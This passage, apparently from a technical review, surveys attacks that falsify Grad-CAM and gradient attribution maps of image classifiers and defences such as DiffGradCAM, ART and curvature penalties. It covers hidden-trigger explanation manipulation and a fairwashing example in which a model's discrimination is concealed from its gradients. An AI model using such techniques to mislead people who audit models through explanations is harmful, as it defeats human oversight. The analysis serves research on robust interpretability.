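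$$G(v) = \varepsilon\,\Big(\big(c_G \textstyle\sum_i v_i\big) \bmod 1\Big)$$

The "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part, so $G$ is a sawtooth that rises steeply, drops back to zero and never exceeds $\varepsilon$. With their settings of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c_G = 10{,}000$, the logits change by at most 0.01, while the slope is 100 almost everywhere.

The fourth version replaces the random network with a detector for a small smiley sticker. When a photograph contains the sticker, the Grad-CAM map highlights it. Otherwise the extra map is zero and Grad-CAM displays the original map, so someone who tested the network on ordinary photographs would find nothing wrong with its maps.

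| Network | What Grad-CAM displays | Accuracy on ImageNet | Distance from the intended map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-16 | its normal map | 71.592% | – |
| Constant extra map | a uniform map | 71.594% | 0.005 |
| Fixed picture | a smiley face | 71.594% | 0.011 |
| Random network | an unrelated map | 71.592% | 0.059 |
| Trigger, no sticker in the image | its normal map | 71.592% | 0.000 |
| Trigger, three stickers in the image | the stickers | 69.048% | 0.00006 |

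The tiny increases in accuracy are rounding errors. The stickers lowered accuracy to 69.048% for the original network too, so the drop doesn't reveal the manipulation.

Viering and colleagues argue that two networks with the same outputs for every image should get the same explanation, which Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee. They don't conclude that Grad-CAM is broken, since it has proved useful for normally trained networks. The main weakness of the attack is that anyone who inspects the code or architecture may find the added parts.

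### Passive and active fooling

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ImageNet classifiers without changing their architecture. They added a penalty to the usual classification loss that pushes the maps to be misleading. They distinguish passive fooling, which makes the maps uninformative, from active fooling, which makes them highlight the wrong object.

They tried three kinds of passive fooling. Location fooling pushes every map towards a frame around the edge of the image. Top-k and centre-mass fooling have the same aims as Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks of the same names, but change the weights instead of the image. For active fooling, they swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck". They used 1,300 composite images that showed both, and kept 200 of these for testing.

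The table gives the results of fine-tuning against Grad-CAM. Each cell shows the percentage of test images on which the fooling succeeded, followed by the percentage top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

| Fooling | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 72.4 | – / 76.1 | – / 74.4 |
| Location | 89.2 / 71.5 | 97.3 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 73.7 |
| Top-k | 96.0 / 72.1 | 99.9 / 74.7 | 98.3 / 73.1 |
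| Centre-mass | 81.0 / 70.6 | 67.3 / 74.7 | 72.7 / 72.4 |
| Active, elephant map | 1.0 / 71.2 | 76.0 / 75.9 | 4.0 / 71.7 |
| Active, firetruck map | 70.0 / 71.2 | 87.5 / 75.9 | 0.0 / 71.7 |

Heo and colleagues chose the thresholds for success by looking at example maps, so the exact percentages are somewhat arbitrary. For centre-mass fooling, they counted a shift of at least a tenth of the image's diagonal as a success. Passive fooling still worked on most images for all three networks and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Active fooling was less reliable and failed on DenseNet-121. On VGG-19 it worked much better when they fine-tuned the network against maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This fine-tuning also swapped the Grad-CAM maps in 96.5% of cases.

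Fooling transferred from LRP to Grad-CAM more often than from Grad-CAM to LRP. On ResNet-50, location fooling against LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 42.1% of images, while location fooling against Grad-CAM fooled LRP on only 0.8%. A user who compared the two maps might therefore have noticed the manipulation aimed at Grad-CAM.

Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed what the network relies on, which would make the new maps correct. Using a DenseNet-121 that had undergone top-k fooling, they perturbed parts of each image in order of their score, starting with the highest, and recorded the effect on the prediction. When they used the original network's map to set the order, the perturbations harmed the fooled network's predictions about as much as the original network's. Using the fooled map harmed them less than choosing pixels at random. The fooled network therefore still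 relied on roughly the same parts of the image, but its Grad-CAM maps no longer showed them.

Adversarial training did not prevent the manipulation, which also worked on a ResNet-50 trained that way. SmoothGrad was harder to fool. Its maps looked convincingly wrong only after the manipulation had lowered VGG-19's top-5 accuracy by about 10 points.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why a network's maps can be altered so freely. Real images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Training fixes how the output changes along that surface, but hardly constrains how it changes in the far more numerous directions that leave the surface. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier there is another with identical outputs on all the data and an almost arbitrary gradient map.

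Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans with a single sigmoid. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The gradient becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so only the financial inputs appear to matter.

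### The part of a logit that softmax ignores

Softmax leaves one such freedom open in every classifier that uses it, because it ignores any shift that all the logits share. Suppose an attacker adds one vector $v$ to the final-layer weights of every class, so that $w_c$ becomes $w_c + v$. In a network with global average pooling, the new CAM and the new logit are

$$\mathrm{CAM}'_c(i,j) = \mathrm{CAM}_c(i,j) + v\cdot f(i,j), \qquad y'_c = y_c + s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} v\cdot f(i,j)$$

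The shift $s$ varies between images but is the same for all classes within an image. It multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^s$, which cancels. The extra map $v \cdot f(i,j)$ doesn't cancel, and the attacker can make it as large as they like by scaling $v$.

In the four-cell picture, the maps are (8, 4, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 2, 2) for "cat", with logits 3 and 1. Suppose one feature map is 1 in the last cell and 0 elsewhere, and the attacker raises its weight by 40 for both classes. The maps become (8, 4, 0, 40) and (0, 0, 2, 42), and the logits become 13 and 11. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.88 both before and after the change, but the dog map now highlights the grass.

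Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, summed the activations in the top left cell of VGG-19's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. The softmax outputs didn't change, and neither did the Grad-CAM maps computed from them. Further training wouldn't remove the change, because the shift doesn't affect the loss and so receives no gradient.

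The shift need not come from the last layer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to all the logits can change their gradients at will. They suggest that the gradient maps of ordinary classifiers look sensible because the logits also carry information about how typical an image is of each class, and they found that strengthening this link during training improved the maps.

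### Explaining a difference between logits

The obvious remedy is to explain something that the shared shift can't alter. Piland, Sweet and Czakja (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, run Grad-CAM on the difference between the logit of the class and an aggregate of the others:

$$\Delta_c = y_c - \beta(y_{-c})$$

Here $y_{-c}$ stands for all logits except $y_c$, and $\beta$ is one of three functions: their mean, their maximum, or the log-sum-exp, $\log\sum_{j\neq c} e^{y_j}$. If every logit rises by $s$, each of these aggregates also rises by $s$, so $\Delta_c$ and its gradient stay the same. For the mean version in a network with global average pooling, the shared vector disappears from the weights directly:

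$$(w_c + v) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq c}(w_j + v) = w_c - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq c} w_j$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. In the four-cell picture, the difference between the dog and cat maps is (8, 4, −2, −2) both before and after the attack, and its highest scores are on the dog.

Piland and colleagues also wrongly state that inflating any single logit leaves the differences unchanged. Raising only the dog logit by 10 raises $\Delta_\text{dog}$ by 10. Explaining logit differences protects against a shift that all the classes share.

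The log-sum-exp version turns out to be an old idea in a new form. With that aggregate, $\Delta_c$ equals $\log\big(p_c/(1-p_c)\big)$, so it depends only on the softmax probability $p_c$, and the two gradients differ by a single factor:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,\nabla\Delta_c$$

Dividing the map by its maximum removes the factor, so this version gives the same map as Grad-CAM on the softmax output, which Lerma and Lucas had found resistant. Lerma and Lucas (2023) warn in a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, that gradients of softmax outputs tend to vanish when the network is very confident. At a probability of 0.9999, the factor is about 0.0001. The difference of logits avoids this numerical problem.

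The choice of aggregate also affects ordinary maps. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows that Grad-CAM on the softmax output is a sum of differences between the target class's map and each rival class's map, weighted by the rivals' probabilities, so the most probable rival counts most. If the target is "Indian elephant" and that rival is "African elephant", subtracting the rival's map may remove most of the animal and leave the few features that distinguish the two species.

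Piland and colleagues measured how much each version differs from Grad-CAM on an unmanipulated DenseNet-121, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The mean squared difference was 0.101 for the maximum, 0.069 for log-sum-exp and less than 0.001 for the mean.

The mean version probably matches so well because the average weight vector over all classes, $\bar w$, should be close to zero in a normally trained classifier. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradients on the class weights add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes $\bar w$, while weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks it. The mean version's weights equal $\frac{K}{K-1}(w_c - \bar w)$, so when $\bar w$ is close to zero, it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by $K/(K-1)$, a factor that normalisation removes.

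### Pushing maps to the border

To test the defence, Piland and colleagues developed their own version of location fooling. They trained a network to match a false target map, which they called a Salience-Hoax Activation Map (SHAM). For a DenseNet, whose final maps have 7 × 7 cells, the target is 1 in 28 cells around the edge and 0 in the middle.

They chose 28 cells so that the false map's entropy, a measure of how widely its scores spread, would match that of real maps. A map that divides its score equally among 28 cells has an entropy of ln 28, or 3.33, and maps from earlier networks trained with guidance from human-drawn maps averaged 3.35. But the false map still looks like a picture frame, so a person who saw several would probably become suspicious.

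The first experiment used photographs of eyes. The classifier had to distinguish a real, healthy iris from six other classes, such as printed photographs, patterned contact lenses and artificial eyes. Piland and colleagues trained five DenseNets to match maps based on human annotations and five to match the false border map. Average accuracy was 0.9723 with the human maps and 0.9766 with the false ones, so accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation. In the example images, Grad-CAM highlighted the border, while all three difference versions highlighted relevant parts of the eye.

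For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained network with equal weight on classification and on matching the border map. For DenseNet-121, a single pass through the data was enough. They then compared the maps of the clean and manipulated networks for the same images. The 2026 revision of the paper gives these mean squared changes, where lower means more resistant:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Mean version of DiffGradCAM |
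|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.2318 | 0.0567 |
| DenseNet | 0.1019 | 0.0460 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.1109 | 0.1153 |

The defence reduced the change by about three quarters on ResNet and by more than half on DenseNet. It brought no gain on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, and Piland and colleagues don't explain why. The size of the benefit on DenseNet is uncertain because the 2025 version of the paper gave 0.2420 for Grad-CAM, more than twice the later figure, but the same 0.0460 for the mean version.

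That first version also tested the other aggregates on DenseNet, where the maximum changed by 0.1200 and log-sum-exp by 0.1050. EigenCAM, which takes the main pattern shared by the feature maps and ignores the class weights, changed by 0.0579, slightly more than the mean version. The revision adds Grad-CAM++, which Lerma and Lucas describe as practically equivalent to Grad-CAM using only the positive gradients. Piland and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ on the mean difference is the most consistently robust, and recommend it for images with several objects.

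A shared shift can't fully explain these results. If fine-tuning had only added the same vector to all the class weights, the mean version would not have changed. EigenCAM depends only on the feature maps, and it changed too, so fine-tuning must also have altered those maps. On ConvNeXt, the manipulation may have worked almost entirely through changes that the subtraction doesn't cancel.

The measure also assesses only the maps' stability, not their faithfulness. The close match with Grad-CAM on clean networks rules out a map that never changes, but Piland and colleagues did not repeat the perturbation test of Heo and colleagues to check whether the maps that stayed stable show what the manipulated networks use.

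### An attacker who trains against the new map

In these experiments, the fine-tuning always targeted an ordinary CAM. An attacker who knew the user would look at a difference map could put that map into the penalty instead, but Piland and colleagues report no test of this. Pixel deflection also looked effective until Athalye and Carlini designed an attack for it.

A small example shows that the subtraction alone can't stop this attacker. Suppose the network has two more feature maps, one with the value 1 in the first cell only and the other with the value 1 in the last cell only. For "dog", the attacker gives the first a weight of −20 and the second a weight of +20. For "cat", the signs are reversed. The maps change as follows:

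| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dog map | (8, 4, 0, 0) | (−12, 4, 0, 20) |
| Cat map | (0, 0, 2, 2) | (20, 0, 2, −18) |
| Difference | (8, 4, −2, −2) | (−32, 4, −2, 38) |

Each class gains as much score as it loses, so the logits are still 3 and 1. The difference map now has its highest score on the grass. Subtraction makes this false score larger because the two classes' scores moved in opposite directions. A supplier could build such feature maps into a network by hand. It is an open question whether fine-tuning would find the same solution without losing accuracy.

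Explaining logit differences would fully remove the false map in only two of the four attacks by Viering and colleagues. The third and fourth versions add the same number to every logit, which cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. In the first two, the extra map passes through VGG-16's later layers, where its gradient generally differs between classes, so some of the false map would remain. An attacker could also make the trigger attack work against this defence by adding a different multiple of the sawtooth to each class's logit. The logits would still barely change, but the steep slopes would no longer cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly use a sine wave with a tiny height and a very high frequency to change the gradients of the loss. Grad-CAM on softmax outputs is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

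Anders and colleagues did test their own defence against an informed attacker. The defence estimates which directions run along the surface on which real images lie and keeps only the part of the gradient in those directions, because an attacker can freely change the rest. When they trained a network specifically to falsify these reduced maps on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the maps stayed much further from the attacker's target than ordinary gradient maps did. However, estimating the directions takes a lot of computation. It took about 48 hours on four graphics cards for CIFAR-10, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

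### Classifiers with a sigmoid for each class

The argument for explaining logit differences relies on softmax, but WSSS classifiers usually apply a separate sigmoid to each logit, so adding the same amount to every logit changes the predictions. In the four-cell picture, raising the logits from 3 and 1 to 13 and 11 raises the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to almost 1 and that of "cat" from 0.73 to almost 1. If an attacker did this across a dataset, the classifier would predict classes that aren't in the images, and anyone who compared its predictions with the image labels would notice.

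Sigmoids don't protect against manipulations that leave every logit unchanged, such as the two opposing feature maps above and the bias trick of Viering and colleagues. The loan classifier of Anders and colleagues has only one output, so there is no other logit to subtract.

With sigmoids, the logit difference is also the wrong quantity to explain, because the probability of "dog" depends on the dog logit alone. Subtracting the other logits could damage a seed even without an attack. Suppose there is no cat in the picture and the cat map is −4 in every cell, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.02. The dog map is still (8, 4, 0, 0), and with a threshold of 20% of the maximum, its seed is the two cells that contain the dog. Subtracting the cat map adds 4 to every cell, so evidence against a cat is counted as evidence for a dog. The difference map is (12, 8, 4, 4), the threshold is 2.4, and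 the seed covers the whole picture, which lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

The mean version may not match Grad-CAM on a classifier with sigmoid outputs, because the gradients on the class weights don't add up to zero and the average weight vector can therefore grow during training. Images with several classes are also a problem, particularly for the maximum version, which might subtract the map of another object that is present, much as AdvCAM did with the bowls on dining tables. Piland and colleagues tested only tasks with one class per image, so the effect on real seeds is unknown.

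For WSSS, altered feature maps may be a more realistic danger than altered class weights. People usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and replace its final layer because their classes differ. That discards any false vector in the old class weights, but changes to the earlier layers could survive. Neither Heo and colleagues nor Piland and colleagues tested whether they do.

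## Training a classifier whose maps stay stable

Someone who trains their own classifier can try to make its maps hard to manipulate. The usual approach extends adversarial training. Each step searches for a small perturbation that changes the map, then adjusts the weights so that the map changes less. Most of these methods work on maps of pixel gradients, so they are less certain to help a segmentation pipeline that uses CAMs.

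### Penalising the change directly

Chen and colleagues published one of the first such methods in 2019. Their objective, IG-NORM, adds a penalty to the classification loss $\ell$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x'} \|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is any image in a small ball around $x$, and $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ is the integrated gradients map of the loss along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$. Each pixel's score is its contribution to the change in the loss, and the scores sum to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, a property called completeness. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the scores.

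If the first objective added up the signed scores instead of their absolute values, with $\lambda = 1$, it would become the largest $\ell(x')$ in the ball, which is ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore controls the map only weakly, because changes of opposite sign cancel. If four pixels contribute −8, −4, 4 and 8, the signed sum is 0 and the absolute sum is 24. A second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the absolute sum to adversarial training. Chen and colleagues prove that the signed and absolute versions are the same for a single-layer network, so the difference matters only in deeper networks.

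*FAR* (2020) derives IG-NORM as a penalty on the difference between two maps, using the original photograph as the reference image for integrated gradients. Users normally choose a fixed reference, often a black image, so the map that training stabilises isn't quite the one they look at.

In a test on flower photographs, 8.1% of the top 1,000 pixels in a normally trained network's attribution maps stayed in the top 1,000 after an attack. The figure rose to 55.9% with adversarial training and 64.7% with IG-NORM. Accuracy on clean images was 86.8% with normal training, 83.8% with adversarial training and 85.3% with IG-NORM. The test set has only 136 images, so the accuracy gap between normal training and IG-NORM is two photographs.

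The objective is hard to optimise. Integrated gradients uses first derivatives, so training on it requires second derivatives, and Chen and colleagues found that training became very unstable as networks got deeper. Even on MNIST, the penalty was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, while the classification loss was about 1. Wang and colleagues later found that IG-NORM gave the most stable maps of the methods they compared on CIFAR-10, but it was slow to train, was sensitive to the initial weights and reduced accuracy.

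### Aligning the gradient with the image

Attributional Robustness Training (ART), by Singh and colleagues, trains the classifier so that its map of pixel gradients resembles the image, instead of penalising changes in the map. Earlier research had found that the pixel gradients of adversarially trained classifiers tend to show this resemblance.

Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the pixels. An attacker wants to make $g(x+\delta) - g(x)$ large. Adding and subtracting the two images gives

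$$g(x+\delta)-g(x) = \big[g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\big] - \big[g(x)-x\big] + \delta$$

By the triangle inequality, the length of the left side is at most the sum of the lengths of the three terms on the right. The original image is also in the ball, so the second bracket can't be longer than the first bracket at its longest. Therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \;\le\; 2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\| + \epsilon$$

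A gradient that stays close to the image throughout the ball can't move far.

The inequality is correct but very loose. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image whose values are all 0.5 has a length of 27.7. If the gradient has length 1 everywhere, it can't change by more than 2, but the right-hand side is at least 53. A similar bound holds with any fixed picture in place of the image, so the inequality gives no reason to choose the image as the target. That choice was based on what researchers had seen in robust classifiers.

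### From lengths to angles

ART measures closeness by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$d(g,x) = 1 - \frac{g\cdot x}{\|g\|\,\|x\|}$$

For two vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. The triangle inequality therefore still works if one first scales the gradient and the image to length 1, but it then limits only how much the gradient's direction can change, not its length.

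This hardly matters for a displayed map, because software divides by the maximum anyway, and neither top-k intersection nor Kendall's correlation depends on scale. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) bases a related training method on that relationship. The bound on angles is still weak. Like the curvature bound, it gives no information once it reaches 2, so it helps only if the cosine between the gradient and the image stays above 0.5 throughout the ball.

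ART also does not minimise this distance alone. It uses a triplet loss, which compares two distances from the same image:

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-\big[d(g^{i^*},x) - d(g^{y},x)\big]\big)\Big)$$

Here $g^y$ is the gradient for the true class and $g^{i^*}$ is the gradient for the wrong class with the highest logit. The loss falls as $g^y$ comes to match the image more closely than $g^{i^*}$ does. If both matched the image perfectly, the loss would still be log 2, or 0.69, so making all the gradients look like the image does little to reduce it.

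The loss can also fall without tightening the bound. If the true class's gradient is at a distance of 0.9 from the image and the rival's is at 1.1, turning the rival's gradient away until its distance is 1.9 lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.31 but leaves the true class's distance at 0.9.

Singh and colleagues compared several objectives on CIFAR-10, which makes it possible to see which of these steps matter. All scores are percentages.

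| What training minimised | Top-100 intersection under attack | Kendall correlation under attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient | 74.78 | 71.40 | 91.34 |
| Euclidean distance between gradient and image | 68.41 | 69.75 | 91.66 |
| Cosine distance between gradient and image | 91.25 | 89.28 | 89.21 |
| Triplet loss (ART) | 92.90 | 91.76 | 89.84 |

The Euclidean version, which the inequality supports, did worse than penalising the change. Switching to cosine distance produced nearly all of the gain, and the triplet loss added a little more. Singh and colleagues think this is because cosine distance avoids the mismatch in scale between gradients and pixel values. The example above suggests that this mismatch is serious. If the gradient equalled an image of 0.5s, an attacker who moved every value by 8/255 could, to a first approximation, change the logit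 by about 48. ART's results are therefore good evidence for alignment as a training target, but the bound explains little of them.

### The training loop

For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, ART does the following:

1. Start from a random point in the ℓ∞ ball of size 8/255 around each image.
2. Take three signed gradient steps of 1.5/255 that raise $L_{\text{attr}}$, clipping the result to the ball each time.
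3. Compute the pixel gradients of the true class and its strongest rival on the perturbed image.
4. Update the weights to lower the classification loss plus 0.5 times $L_{\text{attr}}$, both on the perturbed image.

As in the attacks on gradient maps, ReLU would make the necessary second derivatives zero. ART therefore uses softplus with $\beta = 50$ to compute $L_{\text{attr}}$ and keeps ReLU for the classification loss. Using more than three search steps did not help further. Raising the weight on $L_{\text{attr}}$ made the maps more stable, up to a weight of about 0.75, but reduced accuracy.

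### A stable map implies a stable logit

Singh and colleagues also connect stable maps to stable predictions. Suppose the scores $A_j$ in a map add up to the logit $f_y$. Then for an image $x$ and a perturbed version $x'$,

$$|f_y(x)-f_y(x')| = \Big|\sum_j \big(A_j(x)-A_j(x')\big)\Big| \le \|A(x)-A(x')\|_1$$

If no score changes much, the logit can't change much either. Boopathy and colleagues use the same step to prove their bound for attacks on the predicted class. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) also starts from completeness and concludes that training for stable maps extends training for robust predictions.

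The reverse does not hold. Reversing the four-cell map changes its scores by 24 in total but leaves the logit as it was.

The result also doesn't apply directly to ART. It concerns the actual scores in a map that satisfies completeness, while ART controls only the direction of the plain gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness. If the four-cell map shrinks from (8, 4, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0, 0), the displayed map stays the same, but the logit falls from 3 to 0.75 and a rival class with a logit of 1 wins.

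### What stability costs in accuracy

Singh and colleagues tested integrated gradients maps with the top-$k$ attack of Ghorbani and colleagues at a budget of 8/255. They set $k$ to 1,000 for the flower dataset and 100 for the others. The last column gives accuracy under a separate PGD attack on the predicted class. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
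|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 40.25 | 49.17 | 95.26 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 69.00 | 72.27 | 87.32 | 44.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | ART | 92.90 | 91.76 | 89.84 | 37.58 |
| SVHN | Standard | 60.43 | 56.50 | 95.66 | 0.00 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 39.67 | 55.56 | 92.84 | 50.12 |
| SVHN | ART | 61.37 | 72.60 | 95.47 | 43.56 |
| Flowers | Standard | 38.22 | 56.43 | 93.91 | 0.00 |
| Flowers | Adversarial | 80.84 | 84.14 | 92.64 | 69.85 |
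| Flowers | ART | 79.84 | 84.87 | 93.21 | 33.08 |

ART lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.4 points, compared with 7.9 for adversarial training, and lowered it by less than one point on SVHN and the flower dataset. On CIFAR-10, ART made the maps much more stable than adversarial training did, but not on the flower dataset. On SVHN, adversarial training lowered the top-100 intersection.

ART's predictions were easier to attack on all three datasets, most clearly on the flowers. Singh and colleagues also added the adversarial training loss to ART on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD rose to 52.31%, but the top-100 intersection fell to 74.24% and clean accuracy to 85.33%. Stable maps and robust predictions therefore trade off to some extent, although both improve on standard training.

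It is unclear how much ART improves on IG-NORM, because Singh and colleagues took the IG-NORM scores from Chen and colleagues' paper instead of retraining the networks. The two papers' results differ even without a defence. For the normally trained flower classifier, the top-1,000 intersection was 8% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 38% in Singh and colleagues'.

The 92.90% is also not a worst case. When Singh and colleagues tried to make CIFAR-10 maps resemble those of other images, the top-100 intersection fell to 70.64% for ART and 31.81% for adversarial training. An attacker who only wants to change the map should be able to lower the intersection at least as far as one who must reach a particular target. So either the attack behind the 92.90% missed worse perturbations, or the targeted attack used larger ones, since its original version has no size limit. Ruling out worse perturbations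 would require a certificate.

### Localising birds and segmenting flowers

ART is unusual among these methods because Singh and colleagues also used its maps to find objects. On the CUB bird photographs, they drew a box around the high scores and counted it correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes when the species is known.

| Network | Training | Boxes from gradient map | Boxes from CAM | Species accuracy |
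|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 50.20 | 60.37 | 81.12 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.73 | 55.24 | 70.30 |
| ResNet-50 | ART | 82.65 | 58.87 | 77.51 |
| VGG | Standard | 72.54 | 48.75 | 72.94 |
| VGG | ART | 76.50 | 52.88 | 74.51 |

On ResNet-50, ART improved the boxes from gradient maps by more than 32 points but made the boxes from CAMs slightly worse. On VGG, it improved both kinds by about four points. If the predicted species must also be right, the ResNet-50 boxes from gradient maps score 65.2%, about the same as AdvCAM's 64.9% on the same photographs with a different classifier.

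The different effects on ResNet-50 make sense given what ART trains. Each ResNet-50 logit is the average of a CAM, so

$$\nabla_x y_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\nabla_x\,\mathrm{CAM}_c(i,j)$$

ART shapes the left-hand side, which depends on how strongly the CAM's cells respond to changes in the pixels. The CAM consists of the cells' values, and a cell can have a high value even if it responds little to small changes. Training the gradient therefore affects the CAM only indirectly.

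These results only weakly support using ART in a pipeline that thresholds CAMs. The CAM boxes improved by 4.1 points on one network and worsened by 1.5 on the other, and Singh and colleagues did not report attacks on the trained networks' CAMs. ADL, a method that hides the most discriminative parts of the features during training, did much better on VGG, where 69.4% of its CAM boxes were correct.

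The pipeline could use gradient-based maps instead. Singh and colleagues tested this on 849 flower photographs with human-drawn masks. They smoothed each map and turned it into a mask, then counted a photograph as a success if the classifier named the flower correctly and the mask's IoU with the human-drawn one was at least 0.5.

| Map | Standard training | Adversarial training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
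| Integrated gradients | 0.337 | 0.422 | 0.604 |
| Gradient | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.317 |

The three classifiers' test accuracies were within 1.3 points of each other, so the gain must come mostly from better masks. The results are success rates, so they can't be compared with mIoU on VOC. The photographs are also easier than VOC's scenes, and the test evaluates only the masks, not a segmentation network trained on them.

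ART makes the gradient resemble the photograph, and this resemblance, rather than stability, may explain the gains. A map that follows the outline of a flower will be a better mask even without an attack. The flower results fit this explanation, because adversarial training made integrated gradients about as stable as ART did but produced far fewer good masks.

### Limiting curvature

IG-NORM and ART both search for a damaging perturbation at every training step. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid the search in their 2020 paper. Since their bound on changes in the gradient map depends on the size of $H$, the Hessian of second derivatives, they penalise that size at the training images:

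$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_x \|H(x)\|_F^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the usual loss and $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $H$. Computing $H$ in full would take one backward pass for every pixel value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead draw a random vector $v$ whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The cross terms then average out, and the expected value of $\|Hv\|^2$ is exactly $\|H\|_F^2$. Since $Hv$ is the gradient of $v\cdot\nabla g$, each estimate needs only two backward passes.

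They also prove that smaller weights and smoother activation functions lower the limit on the Hessian, so they add weight decay and train with softplus. Combining all three gave the most stable maps. Their main test adds Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, which is much easier to resist than a perturbation computed to change the map.

Wang and colleagues penalise only the largest curvature, and they tested their method against attribution attacks. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, its maps were about as stable as those from adversarial training, and sometimes more stable.

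The 2026 comparison *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* argues that a penalty may not be necessary, because a large learning rate has much the same effect. Large steps keep training from settling where the loss curves sharply as the weights change, and networks in flatter regions also tend to have lower curvature with respect to the pixels. The experiments used direct attacks on the gradient maps of ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Sensitivity is roughly the distance between the original and attacked maps after scaling both to length 1, so it ranges from 0 to about 2.

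| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, moderate learning rate | 77% | 0.61 |
| Standard, large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on the size of the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Smooth activations throughout training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activations swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

Training with the gradient penalty took about four times as long as training with the large learning rate and gave almost the same result. The maps became perfectly stable only when the classifier did no better than guessing among ten classes (last row).

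In this table, networks with more stable maps often have higher accuracy. This may be partly because the networks were trained from scratch and training stopped at a fixed loss. A normally trained ResNet in another 2026 paper, discussed below, reached 96.3% on the same dataset. The attack used for this table also ran for only 10 steps.

The paper's most relevant finding for CAM-based pipelines is that stability was highly correlated across the attribution methods tested, which included Grad-CAM. Training that stabilises gradient maps may therefore also stabilise Grad-CAM, even if it doesn't make Grad-CAM better at locating objects.

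### Explanation-guided training in 2026

Several papers from 2026 use explanations to guide training, or change training to improve explanations. Their main tests don't attack the map itself.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, look for spurious features with LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. They flag a feature if LIME gives it a high score that a reference network doesn't support, if the output is too sensitive to it, or if its score is unstable. Training then masks these features, penalises the classifier's sensitivity to them and adds adversarial examples. Accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.01 rose from 44.06% to 71.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.06% to 41.96% on CIFAR-100. These attacks aim to change the predicted class, and the paper gives no figures for the stability of the maps. Because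 the method includes adversarial training, the comparison with the baseline doesn't show how much LIME contributed.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with a block that blurs the feature maps after the network's first stage and adds the result back to the originals. The paper measures stability by comparing saliency maps before and after adding Gaussian noise that leaves the prediction unchanged. Adversarial training made the two maps more similar, and adding the blurring block increased the similarity further.

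Accuracy fell sharply on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 90.9% to 80.5% with adversarial training and to 80.8% with the block. On Imagenette, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the block, although the perturbation budget in training was only 1/255.

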